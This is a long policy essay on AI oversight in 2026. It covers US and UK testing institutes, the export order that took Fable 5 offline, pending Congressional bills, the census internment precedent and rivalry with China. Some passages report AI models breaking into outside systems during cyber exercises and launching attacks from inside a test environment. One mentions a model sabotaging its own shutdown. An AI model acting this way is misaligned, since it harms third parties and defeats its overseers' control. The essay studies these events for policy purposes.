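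CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department forced it offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's findings had little influence on what happened. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to let the models return.

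Officials did use an existing institution that month, but under the lesser-evil argument it was the wrong one. The Atlantic Council notes that BIS, the export-control bureau, has regulated encryption software for decades. It could restrict a model immediately, although it is not mainly a model-testing agency. CAISI could test models but had no authority to restrict them. Officials in a hurry chose BIS for its authority and went without much of the testing expertise.

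CAISI regained some influence when the government needed someone to check Anthropic's repairs before deciding whether Fable 5 was safe enough to bring back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so the public learned its opinion from the company it had tested. If Anthropic reported that opinion accurately, it is awkward for the administration, because the supposed weakness of the old safeguards was the reason for the order.

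By early July, the *Financial Times* was reporting that CAISI and the NSA would both play "a crucial role" in setting and monitoring standards for releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. This is the comeback Leicht cites.

His example looked weaker by the autumn. A second director had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics of the change fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money, and both could be right. Technical skill won the centre a role again, but not independence or the right to publish.

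### The summer's hacking incidents

During the summer, AI models themselves broke into real computer systems. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four more between July and September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity exercises.

No American agency had a clear duty to investigate, and private researchers examined the Hugging Face case. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, ABC News reports. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Claire Carter, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence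 leads it and that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members.

The choice of leader fits the forecast that security officials will take over, but the pact fits it poorly, because a government seeking control would be unlikely to ask companies to police themselves. Neither response gave the job to a civilian agency with legal powers, and no such agency existed.

Leicht suggests filling the gap with a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel people to produce evidence but cannot regulate anyone. He argues that such a body would tell the government what had happened before the intelligence agencies worked it out themselves and acted alone. This is one of the cheaper proposals in the debate, and it gives officials much less power to abuse than licensing would.

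### Britain's testing institute

UK AISI has no more power to block a release than CAISI, but by Transformer's count it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It also seems to get more done. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The companies could then fix those flaws, which improves safety but doesn't change who decides whether a model is released.

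Leicht mentions that the institute also had an accident, in which Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside its testing environment. A government that wants civilians to test dangerous models has to accept that civilians can lose control of them too.

The institute influenced policy more directly when it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. The next day he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by Liam Byrne, the MP who asked him about AI, records the institute's view that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. The institute also believed, while stressing that it was highly uncertain, that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. It warned that current safety methods have "significant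 limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham was also concerned because hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with help from AI. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

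He proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

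Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when Britain chairs the group in 2027. UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the government has put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

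None of this binds an AI developer yet. The closest thing to a new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend cyber rules to data centres. The bill would regulate the possible victims of an attack much more than the companies whose models might help carry one out.

The British response was far more open than the American one. A civilian institute gave a warning, the prime minister read parts of it aloud in Parliament and promised to publish it that afternoon, and MPs could question him about it. The institute had existed for three years, and Burnham credited his predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding it. This is fairly good evidence that a civilian body set up before a crisis can shape how a government learns and talks about a danger.

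The British case is weaker evidence that such a body keeps security agencies out. Britain has little frontier AI to take over, apart from Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. Its security agencies are already close to the institute. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Burnham has so far asked companies to cooperate, so no one knows what he would do if one of them refused.

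### European and state laws

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union had a binding law written before the alarm. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, and can ultimately require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act let the Commission enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Mythos, the export order and GPT-5.6's delayed launch all came during that year.

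The Act would not have helped Europeans much in June. European customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else because of a decision in Washington, and a law about which models may enter the European market cannot make an American company supply one. The Act also leaves national security to the member states and does not cover AI systems used only for military or security purposes. If the French or German government decided to take control of a domestic developer for defence reasons, this civilian law would mostly not apply.

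California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, and it protects whistleblowers. The definition of these incidents covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and it separately covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into a stranger's network during a test and hurt nobody may have fallen outside both parts. Legislators had prepared for a different accident from the one that happened, which is a risk with any early state or federal law.

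The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The act was not due to take effect until 2027. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, urged supporters of regulation to accept it despite its flaws, because he expected no federal action on AI safety for years. Congress has not acted so far, but the executive branch did within twelve months. It did so without a new law, and the state laws gave it nothing it could use.

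The states gave the federal government no reason to hesitate, since they cannot stop it from using export controls. The federal government was instead putting pressure on the states. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to look for grants they could withhold. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, and he expected lawsuits against RAISE and similar laws to fail. He took the threat to funding more seriously. More than $21 billion of broadband money was potentially at stake, though rich states like California and New York can better afford to lose their share than poorer ones.

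### Did having a regulator make a difference?

| Body | Power over a release | What it did in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Found flaws in new models; warned the prime minister | Safer products and a more open debate |
| CAISI | None | Tested Fable 5 and its safeguards | Some influence on Fable's return, little on its removal |
| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model, from August | Could not yet enforce the duties in June | None on the June order |
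| California | None; can fine developers that break disclosure rules | Required published safety frameworks | None on the June order |
| BIS | Can impose a licence requirement at once | Ordered Anthropic to get licences | Two models offline for everyone |

Civilian AI bodies changed very few decisions about whether the public could use a model, and they had similarly little effect on when officials acted. The Commerce Department sent its letter three days after Fable 5's release, before the administration's new testing process existed and without waiting for a written finding from anyone. Critics of the lesser-evil argument can fairly say that the United States and Britain had civilian testing institutes and Europe had a law, but none of these restrained officials.

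Advocates can reply that this was never the kind of regulation they wanted. In June, none of the specialist AI bodies in the table had a usable power to stop a release. The NRC in 1979 and the FAA on the morning of 11 September could act immediately, and presidents let them. The lack of such a power explains the American events better than a preference among officials for security agencies, since the body they chose in June was a civilian one. It also makes the advocates' case harder to make, because a testing institute with a small budget would not be enough, and critics most fear a regulator that can halt a release at once.

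The effect on openness is clearer. In Britain, people could read the institute's warning. In the United States, after GPT-5.6's limited launch ended, a White House official denied that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) also reports the official's view that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". A statutory regulator could not easily say that, because it would have had to issue a decision in its own name. Even the export order was more open than the informal request to OpenAI, because it produced a letter that members of Congress could ask about and a customer could challenge in court.

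The comparison is still rough, because Burnham wants more AI safety rules and Trump came to office wanting fewer, so their governments would probably have behaved differently even with identical institutions. CAISI was also weak partly by the administration's choice. Its experience is reasonable evidence of what happens to a civilian body without a statute to protect it, but not of what a well-funded regulator would do under a sympathetic president.

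The Bureau of Industry and Security has the power to restrict AI models, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the expertise to evaluate them. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Congressional committees would see the evidence within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after thirty days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies, which now show CAISI their models voluntarily, may stop if what they reveal can get a product banned.

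Congress has less ambitious bills ready for the next policy window. One would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. A draft of a larger bill would authorize $100 million and have CAISI oversee licensed auditors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until "some scary thing happens" and legislators want a stronger CAISI. Kingdon's theory suggests that they would then take whichever proposal was most readily available. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, so an effort to strengthen this civilian testing body could place it inside the security establishment.

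## Whether civilian oversight hands security agencies their tools

Moving CAISI into the Defense Department would be one way to hand civilian oversight to security officials. Many opponents of regulation think this could happen without moving any agency. To control frontier AI, a security agency has to know who is building it, what they are training and how dangerous it is, and it needs a way to stop a release. A civilian regulator needs the same information and power, so a country that sets one up early has already built much of what a security agency would need to take over.

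This objection is worse for the lesser-evil argument than complaints about compliance costs, because it reverses the fourth premise. In the earlier model, suppose that regulation raises the chance of a takeover from 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves the harm at 10. The expected harm avoided is then 6 − 7 = −1, so the country pays for regulation that makes a takeover more likely.

### What each tool could become

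| Tool | What it gives a civilian regulator | How a security agency could use it | What would stop that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Names, owners and contacts | A list of companies to vet or pressure | Little, though a short public list gives away no secrets |
| Reporting duty | Training plans, test results, security measures | Early warning of which models to delay or acquire | A law limiting who sees the reports and what they may do with them |
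| Compute threshold | A line that decides who must comply | Lowering the line to reach smaller developers, or attaching new duties to it | Letting only Congress lower it |
| Testing institute | Skilled staff and early access to models | Picking out capabilities it wants, or testing slowly to hold up a release | Deadlines and published results |
| Release permit | Legal power to refuse | Refusing, or setting conditions, for reasons unrelated to safety | Listed grounds, written reasons and quick court review |

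The permit matters most because it lets an official stop a product without having to find a legal argument for doing so. The leading American developers are already well known, so the register matters least.

A threshold that looks harmless in one rule is easy for other drafters to reuse for a different purpose. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations appears in Biden's 2023 reporting duty, in an export rule of January 2025, in a Senate bill that would require testing and in a House bill that would let the government halt a model.

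Officials who test models are more likely to abuse that role by delaying than by refusing outright. Leicht expects that once the NSA sees models first, officials will realise they can drag out an evaluation, or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. Such delays would be hard to challenge in court because there would be no decision to contest.

### The 1940 census

Americans have seen a civilian agency's records used this way before. In 1940 the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, asked every household about race and birthplace. Under a 1929 law, the bureau could use the answers only for statistics, and only its sworn staff could look at a person's form.

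*After Pearl Harbor* (2000), an archival study by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, shows that the Census Bureau began publishing figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack of 7 December 1941. In January its director told advisers that if the military found people missing from an area, he would help it check on individuals. In late February, soon after President Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from the West Coast, the bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to work for the army command there. It also supplied counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, in some cities block by block.

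The army used such counts to plan 108 removal districts of roughly a thousand people each, then posted orders telling families where to report. In its final report, the army called the 1940 census the most important single source of information before the removal. The government interned about 120,000 people, around two-thirds of them American citizens. Unlike a separate federal register of foreigners, the census included citizens.

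The tables broke no law, because they named nobody. Congress removed the protection for names on 27 March 1942, less than four months after Pearl Harbor, when the Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary give any census information to any federal agency for use in the war, despite earlier laws. In *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007), Seltzer and Anderson document a disclosure of a kind the bureau had long denied making. In August 1943 the Treasury Department, which ran the Secret Service, asked the bureau to identify people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied 79 names within about a week. Washington was far outside the removal zone, so the census's documented contribution to the internment is the small-area tables, not lists of names.

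The wartime power lapsed in 1947. That year the attorney general asked for census records on particular people for the FBI, and the Census Bureau refused. In 1954 Congress put the old protections into Title 13 of the US Code, which limits individual records to sworn staff and statistical purposes. An employee who discloses them can go to prison for five years. Congress later protected the copies of census forms that companies keep, and in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the PATRIOT Act had not overridden these protections.

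The repair has held for individual records, but it did not cover aggregate tables. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave customs officials counts of people of Arab ancestry by city and postal code. This was legal, and the bureau tightened its internal review only after the documents became public. Congress can also weaken a confidentiality law, as it did when the PATRIOT Act opened confidential education surveys to terrorism investigators who obtained a court order.

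An AI company would be harder to hide in official statistics than a family. Only a handful of American developers train the largest models, so removing their names from a table would protect none of them. But AI companies can defend themselves far better than the interned families could, because they have lawyers who can be in court within days and customers who notice when a product disappears.

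### AI rules that officials could have redirected

Biden's 2023 order is the nearest AI parallel, because it used a defence statute, the Defense Production Act, to collect information for safety purposes. The Commerce Department had to consult the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence on which models to cover. The act bars disclosure of companies' confidential information unless the president decides that national defence requires it.

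In 2024 the department's export bureau, BIS, proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into regular reports, but never finished it. If it had, BIS would already have had a file on every large American model when it forced Fable 5 offline in 2026. This is about the closest the objection comes to a ready-made example.

The reporting duty's later history gives the objectors less support. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the reports, and the next administration scrapped the duty when it could have expanded it. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the order's requirements small compared with the system the Trump administration later built without them.

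The export rule of January 2025, known as the "diffusion rule", came closer to direct control. It mainly governed chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. It exempted open weights. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. If the rule had survived, officials would have had firmer authority over weights in June 2026. It still would not have given officials a clear right to cut off Fable's customers, because those customers never received the weights.

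Some investors think officials intended to control AI all along. In December 2024, Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm funds AI start-ups, said on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that spring not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, they said two or three large companies would work closely with the government, which would protect them from competition and dictate what they did. When he objected that the mathematics was already public, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

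Andreessen had backed Trump by then and had money at stake. The best evidence against his account is the administration's published policy. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them, and Biden's memorandum that October let developers decide whether to release their models. Some officials may still have said what he claims. If so, their views did not become policy, but a start-up founder could reasonably worry about who would run the next regulator.

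Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which also builds nuclear weapons. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

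The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill does not authorize nationalization, since the options would go to Congress as proposals. But a department would be very well placed to carry it out if it already held the weights, had tested the models in classified facilities and had drawn up plans for monitoring computing hardware. The bill has no rule on who else in government could use what the companies hand over.

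Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but predicts that the duty to supply information would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". That is too confident, because most of what the blog warns about would require another act of Congress. Still, the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements within a year.

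The usual worry is that civilian oversight will hand security agencies their tools, but under the executive order of June 2026 a security agency is building the tools first. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says the order builds the "scaffolding" for mandatory review while disclaiming any intention to require it. The article approves, arguing that the NSA's cyber benchmark could support a legal threshold because whether a model can exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, and that only a binding rule would reach a reckless developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected standards. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit their models to an American signals-intelligence agency.

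### Control without the tools

Supporters of regulation can reply that the government took control of releases in 2026 with hardly any of these tools. The reporting duty and the diffusion rule were gone, no statute required a permit, and CAISI tested only the models that companies chose to show it. Officials relied on an old export law and phone calls. In Leicht's account, developers went along because they feared what the government might do if they refused, and they never tested whether it would act. If officials could act without these tools then, refusing to create them now offers little protection.

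This is a good answer to the claim that regulation makes a takeover possible, but not a full answer to the claim that regulation makes one easier to sustain. The export order was legally doubtful and lasted only eighteen days. An official with a permit system would have had a stronger legal basis and could have kept such an order in force longer.

Officials also depended on companies for information. They learned about Mythos because Anthropic told them, and a company that regretted sharing such information could say less next time. A legal duty to report would remove that choice. In the model's terms, badly designed tools probably raise L<sub>1</sub>, the harm of a takeover, more than p<sub>1</sub>, its probability. Drafters have to work out how to give civilians enough power to be useful while making that power hard for anyone else to use.

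### Designs that keep oversight civilian

The main proposed safeguards are limits on data use, court review, expiry dates, outside evaluators and an incident investigator that cannot regulate. Besides the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, two U.S. House bills from July 2026 show how far legislators have adopted them: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table uses their July texts.

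| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | Homeland Security, consulting the director of national intelligence | Energy |
| Limits on sharing data within government | "Need to know" for incident and risk reports | None | None |
| Who can widen coverage | Congress; officials can only raise the thresholds | Homeland Security, by annual rule | Energy proposes, Congress must approve |
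| Court review | After a final order | On petition within 60 days of an order | No special procedure |
| Expiry | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; final orders are renewable | None | The programme ends after seven years |
| Outside evaluators | Required for the largest developers | None | Classified assessments where feasible |
| Separate incident investigator | No | No | No |
| Blocks use of older laws | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No | No |

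**Data use.** The census rule is the obvious model, and none of the bills comes close to it. FRONTIER limits access to incident and risk reports to people with a specific need to know, which could include an NSA analyst. It also exempts evaluators' reports from freedom-of-information requests, as the Kill Switch Act does for everything companies submit in confidence. These exemptions block journalists but not other agencies, though FRONTIER does make companies publish redacted versions. A complete ban on sharing would be unwise, because counter-intelligence officers should be told if a foreign state steals a model's weights. A law could list the purposes for which sharing is allowed and forbid it for all others.

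Under FRONTIER, state attorneys general can choose to receive the incident reports, a protection the census never had. This would make it harder for a federal agency to be the only one that knew about an incident.

Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have thirty more to decide. Until a final order, courts could review the suspension only on constitutional grounds, so a company could wait about six weeks for any other review. The order against Fable kept it offline for eighteen days, and a suspension under FRONTIER could have done the same before that review became available.

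It would still have improved on what happened. The secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. He would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait.

Final orders last ninety days, and the secretary can renew them indefinitely, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at the time. Under the much looser Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders never expire, and a company's appeal fails if the department does not answer it within five days. But officials could act only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, and a jailbreak like the one reported in June would probably not qualify.

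**Outside evaluators.** FRONTIER would make the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to assess their safety measures at least every six months. This would keep expertise outside government. Congressional auditors would report each year on whether the evaluators were independent of the industry, but independence from the government gets less attention. The department that licenses an evaluator could revoke its licence, and an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

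The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors to the NSA's existing process, because the agency both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers they would assess. But the Pentagon funds these centres, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting a security agency. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early, which would help outsiders detect favouritism.

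An incident investigator can collect sensitive information without gaining control over companies, as the National Transportation Safety Board does. The board cannot ground an airline, and the law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies are less afraid to be frank. A security agency would gain little by capturing such a body. But when the attorney general finds that a crash may have been a crime, the board must give up the lead to the FBI. An AI investigator might also have to give up the lead whenever a model's behaviour looked like an attack. Both House bills would send incident reports to the same department that could order a shutdown.

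FRONTIER would make its procedure the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it said so expressly, and a company could sue to block one. This is FRONTIER's most important clause for the lesser-evil argument because it answers the objection that a new regulator would just give officials another power to use against companies.

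But the clause has a large gap. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An official who claimed a smaller danger, or who cited foreign military intelligence as the June letter did, could argue that export law was still available. A judge could find that the official had mislabeled the danger, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may never go to court. Conner's broader proposal would apply disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to any restriction on a model, whatever law officials use.

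FRONTIER also has no protection for whistleblowers. That is a serious omission if the worry is secret misuse, because an employee would probably be the first to notice.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has passed either chamber. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A sponsor from each party introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

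Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe two rival proposals that appeared in the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which they say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with this Congress and have to be reintroduced in the next, which Democrats will control.

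The White House is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An intelligence official's task force is therefore requesting the outside evaluation that was supposed to keep expertise away from the intelligence agencies, and no statute specifies who sees the results.

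The timetable in the SAFE draft should worry anyone who takes seriously the objection that civilian oversight would give security agencies a ready-made tool. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for eighteen months. FRONTIER's July text has a milder version of the same problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill became law, and would need a technical assessment only if the department had already published its methods.

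## Whether rivalry with China overrides domestic regulation

Congress could fix these timetables, but a better-drafted law would achieve little if officials would take control of AI anyway for fear that China will get ahead. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project depends heavily on that fear. In the failures that Sears studied, the great powers could not agree to put shared danger ahead of national advantage.

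In the earlier model, rivalry would raise both p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>. If it raises both to 0.9, regulation does not change the chance of a takeover, and the strong form of the lesser-evil argument, that early rules prevent a takeover, fails. But the case for the weak form improves, because making a takeover less harmful is worth more when a takeover is more likely. A law that reduces the harm of a takeover from 10 to 8 now avoids 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 units of expected harm, compared with 1.2 when the chance was 0.6.

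The weak form fails too, but only if rivalry also removes the courts, deadlines and published reasons that would make control milder. That could happen, because officials who never feel safely ahead of China may never decide that the emergency is over.

### How a precaution comes to look like a threat

International-relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. John Herz named it in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed the theory in 1978. It works in steps:

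1. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each looks after its own security.
2. One state takes a precaution, such as keeping a technology from its rival.
3. The rival cannot be sure why, and a wrong guess could be disastrous, so it plans for the worst.
4. It takes a precaution of its own.
5. The first state sees this as proof that it was right to worry, and does more.

Both countries can end up less secure even if neither wants a conflict. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive measures look the same as offensive ones. AI models with hacking skills meet the second condition, because a model that finds flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack.

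Decisions about chips illustrate how ambiguous each step in the rivalry can be. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to hold back China's military, and Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting foreign computing power and developing their own hardware, according to Abiri. When Washington later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, although it was better than anything they could get at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take this as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards AGI, since a country that was sprinting would take the better chip. But a country would also refuse it if it were preparing for a long contest in which the United States might cut off supplies at any time.

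With AI models, each government's suspicions have more directly increased the other's. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public as a safety measure. The Cairo Review says news reports in June 2026 then suggested that the NSA was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese officials worried that Washington would use the model against them, and they met leading companies to discuss keeping China's best models within the country (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)).

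The Chinese and American governments could each describe their own technology restrictions as routine and the other's as hostile. On 16 October China proposed new limits on technology exports, including AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the change as routine and not aimed at any country. Four days later China's commerce ministry condemned an American order that told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

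In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets to benefit companies in China. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges, but in October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

China has restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

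The dilemma also extends beyond the two rivals. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes governments seeking domestic control over the data, chips, talent and energy that AI needs, because depending on another country has come to seem dangerous. As more governments do this, they cooperate less and create the hostile conditions they were preparing for. Frazier also expects money to move towards military uses and classified laboratories, which would give security agencies a larger role even in countries that have no quarrel with China.

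### The race as an argument against rules

Rivalry can also keep governments from creating a regulator in the first place. In the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments put off oversight until they have won the race, an attitude Abiri sums up as "win first, tidy up later".

The argument that rivalry with China overrides domestic regulation makes sense only if the winner's lead lasts, the rules slow development enough to affect the race, and winning adds more security than a hasty release takes away.

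Abiri's evidence is strongest against the first assumption. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones by early 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and had attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. But those comparisons covered general ability, and an intelligence service could benefit greatly from a hacking model that its rivals will not match for six months. Abiri accepts that a short lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. Much of the research Abiri cites on the second assumption concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to how AI rules affect developers.

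China has made a milder version of the same sacrifice. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have imposed blanket licensing and an unrealistic standard of accuracy. The final version dropped both but kept the political censorship, security assessments and filing requirements. Rivalry weakens international agreements too. The Bletchley Declaration, which countries adopted at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, contained only one binding commitment, to meet again.

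This outcome differs from the takeover that supporters of the lesser-evil argument fear, but the two can occur together, as they did in the United States in 2026. A bill has to survive hearings and votes, where opponents can argue that it helps China. An export order needs neither, so the race argument is much less of an obstacle to one. Rivalry may therefore block civilian rules while leaving security powers untouched. This is a reason to doubt that Congress will act in time, but it is little evidence about whether a law would work if passed.

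### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivalry to have more violent effects. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to threaten to disable the project before either happens. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

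Its ladder of attacks begins with spying on developers' messages. Hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Defence would be difficult because putting a huge data centre deep underground would take several extra years and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

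If the paper is right, intelligence agencies must watch foreign AI laboratories and protect American ones whatever Congress decides, because a civilian licensing office cannot. But they can do both jobs without deciding when Anthropic may sell a product. The paper also gives a government a strong reason to avoid the most extreme kind of takeover, an American Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites could easily spot such a project in the desert, many of the researchers it would need are Chinese nationals, and Beijing would act before it succeeded.

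The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes and so must know how close the rival is. That can be hard to judge, since training a dangerous model can look much like ordinary work in a data centre. States have used sabotage before, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and did not do it. Preparing for sabotage would also worsen the security dilemma, because a company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage.

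### How American warnings sound in Beijing

Chinese officials judge American intentions partly by what American companies say. The Cairo Review argues that leading developers have combined two separate claims, that advanced AI could cause catastrophes and that the United States must stay ahead of China in building it. Amodei, for instance, has argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals. A Chinese official who hears a chief executive compare a product to nuclear weapons and call for an American lead can reasonably suspect that the company is part of a national project.

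Other facts support the suspicion. A former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese analysts took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington would not let a private company's scruples limit the state. But the dispute is at least as good evidence for the opposite view, since a company that was simply an arm of the government would be unlikely to sue the defense secretary, as Anthropic did.

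Americans make the same mistake in reverse when they treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry. This is some evidence against the American view, though outsiders would struggle to find proof of such involvement if it existed.

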